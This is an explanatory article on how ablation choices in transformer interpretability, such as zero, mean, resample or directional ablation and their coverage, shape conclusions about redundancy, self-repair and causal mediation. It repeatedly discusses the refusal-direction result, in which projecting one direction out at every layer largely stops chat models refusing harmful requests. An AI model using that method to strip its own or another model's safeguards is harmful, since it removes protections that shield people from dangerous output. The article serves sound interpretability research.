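# How the choice of ablation decides whether a neural network looks redundant

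## Components, directions and ablation in a transformer

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a neural network does. They replace the part's activity with a value that does not carry its normal signal and see how the output changes. In language models, ablating a single attention head often changes very little. But when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed one direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, at every layer and token position, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

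A head and a direction are different kinds of object, and the two experiments also modify different amounts of the network. Comparing them requires some terms, most of them from the transformer architecture.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, one layer after another. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

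Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small). At each token position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then uses these weights to bring information from their vectors to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons, of which GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer.

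Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If x is the vector at one position when a layer begins, the layer does this:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another by writing to it and reading from it. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

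After the last layer, the model rescales the stream by a normalization factor and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the model assigns it.

A component is a part of the network that writes to the residual stream, such as a head, an MLP or a whole layer. This roughly follows Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, who also count single neurons and the embedding. Usage varies between papers, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the word for anything one might ablate, including a direction.

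Some recent models have several parallel residual streams instead of one. DeepSeek (2026) lists "manifold-constrained hyper-connections" among the innovations of its V4 models, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified version with four streams. In such a model, each attention or MLP block takes in a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to all of them in different proportions, while another learned matrix mixes the streams with one another. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The chat models in the refusal experiments all had a single stream, so how far the findings extend to models with several is an open question.

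### Directions and projections

The residual stream at one position is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector r of length one. The dot product r·x, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, measures how much of that direction an activation x contains. This number is the projection of x onto r. Researchers who think a model represents a concept along r treat the projection as the amount of that concept present in x.

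Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let x = (2, 1). Then

r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Directional ablation subtracts this amount of r from the activation:

x' = x − r(r·x)

In the example, x' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The projection of x' onto r is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so nothing is left along that direction. The part of x at right angles to r is unchanged. Both entries changed, although the operation removed information along only one dimension.

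Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The stream's individual entries therefore have no special status, and there is no strong reason to expect a concept to sit in just one of them. Neurons inside an MLP are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which does give their axes a special status. Setting one neuron to zero is also a directional ablation, with r pointing along that neuron's axis, but it happens in the MLP's internal space and not in the stream.

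Projections add up just as the writes do. Suppose one head wrote (1.5, 0) and another wrote (0.5, 1), which sum to the vector x above. Their projections onto r are 0.9 and 1.1, which add up to 2. The amount of a signal in the stream can therefore come from many components, none of which supplies most of it.

Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every token position, twice in each layer, first to the stream as it enters the layer and again between attention and the MLP. This keeps the model from carrying the direction from one layer to the next.

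### What to put in place of a removed component

Removing a head sounds simpler than removing a direction, but there is a complication. The rest of the network expects a vector from that head and will do arithmetic on whatever arrives, so an ablation always has to supply something. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, makes the point that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Three replacements are in common use:

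- **Zero ablation** writes a vector of zeros.
- **Mean ablation** writes the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** writes the output that the component produced on a different input, usually drawn at random, and repeats this over many draws.

Replacing an activation with zero is the easiest ablation to implement but the hardest to justify because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) say in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, an activation of zero has no special meaning. If a head's output always includes a large constant that later layers rely on, zeroing the head removes that constant along with the part that varies with the input. This can put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training.

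Mean ablation and resampling can give different results. Suppose a component outputs 1, 3 or 5 with equal frequency, and a later neuron outputs the amount by which that number exceeds 4, or 0 if it doesn't. Mean ablation always replaces the component's output with 3, so the neuron always outputs 0. Resampling replaces it with 5 a third of the time, so the neuron outputs 1 in those cases and one third on average. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect* that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different activations. They think resampling is probably the most principled choice, since the network actually produces every inserted value. Resampling is noisy, so they averaged over 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

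*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) stresses that both methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and leave in place whatever is constant. If a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces a component's output with its output on "The Louvre is in", the ablation removes the identity of the landmark, but not the fact that the sentence is in English or that it calls for a place name. This is often what the researcher wants, but it means that a result of "no effect" depends on the chosen prompts.

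Li and Janson distinguish two problems that arise when ablation changes a component's output. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the inserted value carries misleading information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the component's output, a method they call optimal ablation. No other input-independent replacement can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

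The test case was GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median head or MLP, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So on this task, the inserted value caused most of the damage that the standard methods measured. This is one task on one small model, but the gaps are large enough that a statement such as "ablating the head reduced performance by 0.4 logits" is hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the head's output.

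The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Oskin trained a model on the GPT-2 small design and looked for the few components responsible for each prediction. Ablating those components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values, so the three methods roughly agreed. Oskin then kept only those components and replaced all the others. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Oskin's explanation is that much of what a model's components add at a position makes the token it finally predicts less likely. Zeroing the other components removes these contributions too, which makes the few that remain look more effective than they are.

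Directional ablation involves the same choice, although papers discuss it less often. The formula x' = x − r(r·x) sets the projection onto r to zero, but its usual value on neutral inputs may not be zero. One could instead set it to its mean.

### Direct and total effect

There are two ways to measure the effect of ablating a component. The total effect is the change in the answer when all later components process the altered stream. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer, with everything else held fixed. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures the total effect by replacing a head's output where it occurs and letting the model run on. For the direct effect, it runs the model normally to the end, then subtracts the head's original output from the final stream and adds the replacement.

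The direct effect is easy to calculate because the residual stream is a sum. If the final normalization factor is held fixed, each logit is the sum of one contribution from each component, plus a constant. A component's contribution to the correct token's logit is the dot product of its output with the vector that the unembedding matrix assigns to that token. McGrath and colleagues note that only components at the final token position can directly affect the next-token prediction. Anything computed at an earlier position must pass through a later attention head to reach the final position, so its effect is indirect.

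In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. They replace its output with one from an unrelated text, whose direct effect is close to zero, so the head's contribution falls by 0.5. If nothing else changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, later components must have made up the other 0.3. This is an instance of self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and offset part of the loss. If the logit instead fell by 0.9, the extra 0.4 would come from later components that depended on the head and did worse without it.

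A small total effect alone therefore does not show whether the head contributed little or contributed a good deal that other components then replaced.

### "Single direction" in 2018 and since

The term "single direction" predates the work on refusal and has not always had the same meaning. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network and a 50-layer residual network. They defined a single direction as the activation of one unit, of one feature map (the output of one learned filter across all positions in an image), or of some linear combination of units.

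They tested how well a network survives the loss of more and more single directions by clamping units or feature maps to zero in random order and tracking accuracy. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only memorize, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on identical, correctly labelled data, the five that generalized best also withstood the removals better than the five that generalized worst. These results suggested that robustness to losing single directions is a sign of a network that generalizes well.

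They chose zero over the mean because ablating to the mean did more damage in their convolutional networks. Li and Janson found the reverse for the typical component of GPT-2 small. A plausible reason is that units in the convolutional networks output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers often receive zeros.

Morcos and colleagues also described how redundancy could make a memorizing network look robust if it was trained with dropout, which silences random units during training so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. They argued that the network could copy the information in one direction to several others, making just enough copies to survive the usual rate of silencing. Its accuracy would then hold up until an experimenter removed all the copies together. In digit classifiers trained with dropout, accuracy did hold up until the fraction of removed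 units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that, networks trained on shuffled labels were much more sensitive to further removals than those trained on true labels.

A reply soon showed that the result also depends on what one measures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms dropped by 15% and on youth hostels by 23%. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that losing any one unit barely affects overall accuracy. They considered the two sets of findings compatible, because a unit can matter a great deal to a few classes while hardly changing the average.

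Morcos and colleagues defined directions broadly but ablated only single units and feature maps. They tested directions that mix many units by adding random noise, which disturbs many directions at once and removes none of them. The refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues removed at every layer, mixes many entries of the residual stream. Morcos and colleagues' 2018 finding that good networks tolerate the loss of single directions therefore does not extend to this kind of ablation.

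## What each ablation removes and what each claim predicts

Ablating one head differs from ablating a direction at every layer in both unit and coverage. The unit is the kind of thing the ablation removes: a neuron, a head, a layer, a direction, or a subspace (the space that several directions span). Coverage is how many components, layers or token positions the ablation affects. "Granularity" can refer to either or both, which makes it easy to attribute a result to the unit when the coverage produced it.

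| | One place | Many places |
|---|---|---|
| **Component** | One head, MLP or layer | Several heads, MLPs or layers together |
| **Direction** | Projection at one site, such as the stream after layer 4 | Projection at every layer and token position |

Most head ablations belong in the top left cell and the main refusal experiment belongs in the bottom right, so they differ in both choices. Finding out which choice matters requires changing one while keeping the other fixed.

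Removing a component and removing a direction also delete different things. Removing a head deletes everything that head writes, whatever it concerns, but nothing that other components write. Removing a direction everywhere deletes one dimension from each activation, regardless of which components wrote to it.

### What disappears from the sum

Write w_j for the amount that layer j adds to the stream along a direction r. This is the dot product of r with everything that the layer's heads and MLP write. Let w_0 be the amount already in the embedding. Because the stream is a sum and projections add up, the amount in the stream after layer l is

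c_l = Σ_{j≤l} w_j = w_0 + w_1 + … + w_l

Each w_j depends on layer j's input, so an ablation can change later terms as well as delete earlier ones. A prime marks a value after the ablation.

**Removing one head.** Suppose a head in layer k writes h along r. Zero ablation deletes h, so for every layer l from k onwards

c'_l = c_l − h + (the change in what later components write, up to layer l)

Exactly one term disappears if no later component responds to the ablation. If later components write more along r, the expression in brackets measures this self-repair. Under mean ablation, the head still writes its average amount, so the stream loses only the difference between h and that average.

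**Projecting once, after layer m.** This sets c_m to zero and so deletes every term up to and including w_m. The sum then starts again from nothing:

c'_l = w'_{m+1} + … + w'_l, for l > m

Later layers are free to write as much along r as they did before, or more.

**Projecting everywhere** makes c' zero at every point where a component reads the stream. Heads and MLPs can still write along r, but the next projection removes that contribution before any component reads it. Arditi and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as a model in which no component, including the embedding, writes along r.

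*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projects it out at all 80 layers, because later layers could write the direction again if it were projected out at only one layer.

The formula describes a single token position, but attention moves information between positions. If a researcher projects out r at the last token only, the signal remains at earlier tokens, and a later head can copy it to the last token. The copy then enters the sum as a new w'_j.

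The sum also explains why adding a direction requires intervening at fewer layers than removing it. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer but added it at only one, in both cases at all token positions. An amount added after layer m remains part of every later c_l unless some layer cancels it, but deleting the direction after layer m does not stop later layers from writing it again.

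### A worked example

In a hypothetical model, heads A, B and C sit in layers 2, 3 and 4, and each writes 2 along r. Layer 5, the last layer, contains D, a backup head, which is a head that contributes little in the intact model and more once other heads are removed. D writes 2 along r if it reads less than 4 there, and nothing otherwise. No other component writes along r, and the behaviour occurs if the final stream contains at least 3 along r.

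| What the ablation removes | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 | D writes | At the end | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| r once, after layer 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| r once, after layer 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| r everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, then deleted | 0 | No |

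Removing A leaves a total of 4. D reads 4 and writes nothing, so the behaviour survives on B and C, spare copies that were already present. Removing A and B also leaves 4, but C supplies only 2 of it and D supplies the other 2, which is self-repair. Measuring only the total would not distinguish these two cases. Removing A, B and C leaves only the 2 that D writes, which is too little to sustain the behaviour.

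Projecting once after layer 3 deletes what A and B wrote, and from there on the model runs exactly as if both heads were missing. Projecting once after layer 4 does the same for A, B and C. Projecting everywhere also deletes what D writes.

The example can separate the effects of unit and coverage. Suppose a researcher removes r from A's output alone and leaves the rest of that output in place. The unit is now a direction, but the ablation still covers only one head, and the result at the end is 4, the same as for removing A. In this example, the difference in results therefore comes entirely from the change in coverage. If A also wrote something else that the behaviour needed, removing the whole head would do more damage than removing r from its output, so the unit would matter too.

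The effect of projecting out a direction at a single site depends on the site. The behaviour survives a projection after layer 2 or layer 3 but fails after one at layer 4. It is therefore risky to conclude from one layer that a direction does not matter. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests every layer in turn. At each layer, it removes the direction found there by a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) and compares the damage with that from removing random directions at the same layer.

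In the model with four heads, removing any three of A, B, C and D leaves 2 and ends the behaviour, while removing only one or two does not. Finding the right set is harder in a larger model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A projection avoids this search if the direction is already known.

### The same pattern in a trained network

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some MLP neurons compute explicit logical operations, such as "A and not B". One neuron in the first layer separated function words and punctuation ("the", a comma) from content words. Ablating its output changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. But projecting the corresponding direction out of the whole layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction.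 For a neuron that tracked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

Oskin concludes that one must ablate directions rather than single neurons in a redundant network to avoid understating importance, but the comparison doesn't quite establish this. The projection removed the direction from the contributions of every neuron in the layer, so the experiment switched from neurons to directions and affected more neurons at the same time. Ablating all the neurons that carry the signal together might have done as much damage. The figure of 148 is a ratio to the damage from ablating a random direction, which could be tiny, so the ratio alone does not show that the loss was large.

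Another experiment in the same work keeps the unit fixed and widens only the coverage. Beyond the first layer, Oskin could remove the logical neurons from any one layer with little increase in loss. Removing them from all layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, whereas the increases from the single-layer removals added up to about 3.5. This would be expected if layers hold spare copies for one another. Much of the increase is not specific to the logical neurons, though, since removing an equal number of ordinary neurons from each layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

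### Overdetermined causes

Ablating one component is a version of what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Philosophers have long known that the test fails when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that it has redundant causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. Removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes the test, although it would be odd to say that neither had anything to do with the fire.

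In another standard case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Only Suzy's rock broke it, and philosophers say that her throw preempted Billy's.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) applies both cases to neural networks. Spare copies that are active together overdetermine an output. A backup head is like Billy's rock because it has an effect only when the head it backs up is missing. Mueller argues that ordinary ablation detects the head that acts first but misses the backup. But if the backup compensates fully, removing the first head doesn't change the output, so ablating one head at a time detects neither.

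Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown groups of components in a large language model that truly overdetermine an output in this way. Contributions are usually additive, so each one makes a measurable difference. In the worked example, removing A lowers the final amount from 6 to 4, which a graded measure would detect but a yes-or-no measure of the behaviour would miss. But Mueller also notes that researchers often start with graded effects and then keep only the components above some cutoff, which brings the problem back.

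Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the same difficulty in terms of logic gates. In an OR gate any one input is enough, in an AND gate every input is needed, and in what they call an ADDER gate each input contributes a share. They prove that methods which remove parts from the intact model can recover complete AND and ADDER gates, but not complete OR gates. Methods which restore parts to a corrupted run recover complete OR and ADDER gates, but not complete AND gates, so they combine the two approaches. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for one function.

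Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point with a three-part circuit, in which corrupting either input of an OR gate has no effect but restoring either one does. The four heads in the worked example are harder to find than either pure gate. Removing one head from the intact model doesn't change its behaviour. Restoring one to a model in which all four are silent doesn't either, because that gives only 2, while restoring any two gives 4. A researcher who tests the heads one at a time can therefore miss all four, even when testing in both directions.

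Halpern's solution is to hold some facts fixed. Roughly, a set of events is a cause if changing all of them would have prevented the outcome while certain other variables keep their actual values, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. In the forest, the lightning and the match together are one cause, and each is part of it. In the bottle case, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's is not, because no similar choice of fixed facts makes the outcome depend on it.

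In the worked example, this gives a sensible answer where plain ablation does not. D wrote 0 in the intact run. Removing A and B with D frozen at 0 leaves 2, so the behaviour fails. Removing A alone with D frozen leaves 4, so the behaviour survives. The pair A and B is therefore a cause, as are A and C, and B and C, while D is part of no cause. Researchers also freeze later components to isolate a direct effect. McGrath and colleagues suggest using this branch of causal theory to decide whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acted in the intact network or to the layers that compensate for its loss.

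*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) sets out an older version of the definition, which also allows other events to be different. If the arsonist drops no match, the fire does depend on the lightning. The equivalent test in a network is to remove some heads first and then test another. Removing A ends the behaviour if B and D are already gone, and removing D ends it if A and B are already gone, although D wrote nothing in the intact run. Freezing therefore identifies which heads produced the behaviour in this run, while prior removal identifies which heads are able to produce it, which is what a finding that a model "has a backup" is about.

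The theory also measures degrees of responsibility. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern note that someone who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election is less responsible for the result than someone who does so in a 6–5 election. They define the degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the number of other votes that must change before this one becomes decisive. That gives 1/6 in the 11–0 case and 1 in the 6–5 case. Under Halpern's newer definition, the degree is 1/(C+F), where C is the number of events in the cause and F is the number of frozen variables. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies this to the overdetermined forest fire and gets 1/2 each for the lightning and the match. In the worked example, A, B and C each get 1/3, because two heads are removed and one is frozen.

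### A direction as a mediator

The fire needed a flame, though neither the lightning nor the match was necessary. Similarly, no single head in the worked example is necessary, but the total amount of r at the end is, because everything the heads contribute has to pass through it. Mueller calls such a point a causal bottleneck and sees no reason to expect one at the level of single neurons or heads. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer could be one, but it holds so much that identifying it as the bottleneck explains little. Single-direction mediation is in effect the claim that a much narrower bottleneck exists.

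The word "mediation" comes from the study of causes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of interpretability research, treat a network as a graph of causes running from an input x to an output y. A mediator z is a node in between that passes on some of the input's influence. To measure its importance, one lets z take its normal value z₁, then sets it to another value z₂, and compares some measure m of the output:

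IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" means the experimenter imposes the value. The survey calls this the indirect effect because it is the part of the input's influence that travels through z. Apart from the sign, it equals what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect of ablating z. The names differ because the survey is describing an effect of the input, while McGrath and colleagues are describing an effect of the component.

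Measured by the final amount of r, the indirect effect in the worked example is 2 for A alone, 2 for A and B together, 4 for all three heads, and 6 for the direction everywhere. The effect for A and B together is no larger than for A alone because D makes up for B.

Single-direction mediation is a claim about one mediator, the amount of r. The claim is that removing r makes the behaviour disappear and adding r makes it appear. Arditi and colleagues claim both effects for refusal when they call their direction necessary and sufficient.

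For some behaviours, arithmetic guarantees that a necessary direction exists. In the sentence where GPT-2 small must give "John" a higher logit than "Mary", the difference between the logits depends on the dot product of the final residual stream with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. Projecting out that vector difference after the last layer makes the logits equal (leaving aside any constant bias), however many heads contributed to the preference. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence about whether the heads are redundant. Refusal is a more interesting case because a model can refuse in many ways, and no single pair of tokens defines the behaviour.

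Mueller and colleagues compare possible mediators mainly by how fine-grained and how numerous they are. Layers are few and quick to test, but each does so many things that a positive result explains little. Heads and neurons are still few enough to test one by one. However, they also tend to serve several functions, and other heads can compensate for a missing one. Directions can match a single concept more closely, but there are infinitely many candidates. Finding the right one usually requires training something extra, such as a classifier, which can introduce its own errors. Subspaces can express still more, but finding them usually takes labelled data or a specific hypothesis about how the model does the task.

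The survey recommends choosing the unit of ablation by purpose. Testing every head or layer may be enough to locate a behaviour. Subspaces suit a researcher who wants to check a definite hypothesis, and fine-grained units such as directions are a good start for explaining behaviour without one. This advice is reasonable, but the survey gives much less attention to coverage. It discusses coverage mainly in a passage on concept erasure, which notes that studies tended to erase a concept at a single layer and that newer techniques erase it at every layer. The worked example suggests that coverage deserves as much weight as the choice of unit, since the same direction looked dispensable after layer 3 and necessary after layer 4.

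Selection also affects the comparison. A researcher who ablates every head in turn reports on typical heads, whereas one who reports a refusal direction has picked the most effective of many candidates. Most directions are dispensable too. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction at all 80 layers changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions in one run and 44 in another, but the behaviour under study persisted. This control also shows that ablating a direction at every layer is not enough by itself to remove a behaviour.

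### A second copy in another direction

In a variant of the example, A, B and C each write 2 along a second direction s, at right angles to r, in addition to what they write along r. The behaviour occurs if the final stream contains at least 3 along either direction. The intact model ends with 6 along each. Projecting out r everywhere leaves 6 along s, and projecting out s everywhere leaves 6 along r, so the behaviour survives either ablation alone. Removing both directions stops it. Removing the single direction halfway between r and s would also stop it if the heads always wrote equal amounts along the two. But if the proportions vary enough between inputs, removing any single direction will not stop the behaviour on all of them.

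Removing heads A, B and C still ends the behaviour, because it leaves D's 2 along r and nothing along s. Projecting out r does not end it here, although in the original example removing r everywhere left less of the signal than removing three heads did. Neither operation is stronger in general, because ablating a component removes its output along every direction, while ablating a direction removes what all components write along it.

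In a real network, two directions that carry the same signal may well overlap. If the dot product of r and s is q, projecting out r leaves a fraction 1 − q² of what the heads wrote along s. If they wrote 6, an overlap of q = 0.6 leaves 3.84, which is enough for the behaviour, but q = 0.8 leaves 2.16, which is not. Removing one direction can therefore disable a second copy that points roughly the same way, making the network look as if it depends on a single direction.

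With a second copy present, only one of the two parts of single-direction mediation holds: r is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. Adding enough of r to a neutral input produces the behaviour, but removing r from an input that triggers the behaviour does not stop it. So r accounts for the input's whole effect when measured by addition and for none of it when measured by removal.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) proves that a total effect equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, so direct and indirect effects measured for the same change need not add up to the total. Experiments that add a direction therefore can't replace experiments that remove it, or vice versa.

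A null result from directional ablation needs the same caution as one from ablating a head. *Refit the Probe* is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The second copy is one reason it isn't, since a model that keeps its behaviour without r may still have been using r. Partial results are also ambiguous. After *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed its direction at all 80 layers, 9 completions in one run and 5 in the other still showed the behaviour, which could be due to a second copy or to a slightly wrong estimate of the direction.

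### Three readings of "pervasive redundancy"

When researchers say that redundancy is pervasive in language models, they can mean at least three things, and each predicts something different.

| Claim about a behaviour | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Most single components are dispensable | Removing one head, MLP or layer usually leaves the behaviour intact | Most single removals end the behaviour |
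| No small set of components is necessary | Removing any few components together leaves it intact | Some small set whose removal ends it |
| No low-dimensional subspace is necessary | Removing any one or few directions everywhere leaves it intact | One direction whose removal everywhere ends it |

The weakest claim, that most single components are dispensable, has the most support. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of head ablation studies, reports that most heads are dispensable and a few are critical. The critical heads count against the stronger claim about small sets, at least for the tasks in question, because a head whose removal ends a behaviour is by itself a small necessary set.

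Evidence that no small set is necessary is harder to obtain, because a null result has two explanations. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied a model of gene activity in cells, not a language model. It ranked the model's 324 heads, tested 13 ablation conditions, including whole layers and random sets of heads, and found no effect. Replacing attention patterns with uniform ones gave a score of 0.704 for the top five heads and 0.703 for the top ten. Zeroing the MLP output gave 0.704 for layer 15 alone and for layers 13 to 15 together.

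The study describes this as distributed redundancy. But the scores would also be this steady if the measured ability did not depend on those parts at all, and the study itself suggests that the relevant computation lies outside the attention patterns. In the worked example, redundancy is evident because removing a larger set does end the behaviour. Without such a result, it is hard to tell whether the parts are redundant or unused.

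Single-direction mediation contradicts the claim about subspaces but is compatible with the other two. If 100 heads each write 1 along r, with no backup, and a behaviour needs a total of 3, then any 97 heads can be removed without ending the behaviour. Removing 98 ends it, because the total falls to 2. By any ordinary standard, this model's components are highly redundant. But projecting out r everywhere also ends the behaviour, because all 100 heads write along the same line.

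The reverse can also happen. Suppose a single head writes 6 along one of 50 orthogonal directions, with a different direction for each of 50 kinds of input. Suppose also that 3 along any of these directions is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing the head then stops the behaviour for every kind of input, but removing any one direction everywhere stops it for at most one kind.

The contradiction also applies only to the behaviour tested. Arditi and colleagues' refusal result contradicts the claim that no low-dimensional subspace is necessary for refusal in the models they tested. The same models may depend on many directions to recall a fact or resolve a pronoun, and could lose any one of them without much change.

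## Removing one head or one layer

Deleting a single layer usually does little harm to a language model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, and those with more layers kept more of it.

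These are total effects, so they include whatever later layers did to compensate. Measuring that compensation requires recording the later layers' outputs before and after the ablation.

### Whole layers and the Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues did this with a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each prompt they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest, relative to the average logit.

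For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This is unexpected, because ablation deletes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To see where the difference came from, they took these steps for every layer and prompt:

1. Run the model normally and record the direct effect of each attention layer and each MLP.
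2. Run it again with one attention layer's output replaced by its output on another prompt.
3. Record the direct effects of all later attention layers and MLPs in this second run.
4. Subtract the old values from the new ones and add up the differences.

The result is the compensatory effect. For an ablation of the attention in layer m, it is

CE = Σ_{l>m} ΔDE(attention in layer l) + Σ_{l≥m} ΔDE(MLP in layer l)

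where ΔDE is the direct effect after the ablation minus the direct effect before it. The MLP sum starts at m because the MLP in layer m comes after the attention. They also ablated MLPs, in which case both sums start at the next layer.

Suppose the attention in layer 18 adds 2 logits to the top token. After its removal, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and the contribution of the later MLPs rises from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the token's logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2. (These numbers are invented.)

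In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Many late MLPs, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. The compensatory effect includes both changes. The attention layers account for more of it when the ablated layer is early. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

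They then plotted the compensatory effect against the ablated layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a line for each layer. The slope of the line is the share of the loss that later layers restore, and the variance explained measures how closely the prompts follow the line. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. The fit was tightest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. The 92% describes the fit and not the share of the loss restored, since the line would explain 100% of the variance even if later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt.

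The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so these ablations still reduced the logit, but by much less than their direct effects alone would have. The method is less informative at either end of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct contribution to restore, and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

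### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads and measured the effects on general text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE_head

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE_head is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In the earlier example, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a head that helped the correct token is what they call downstream breakage, and they do not count it as repair.

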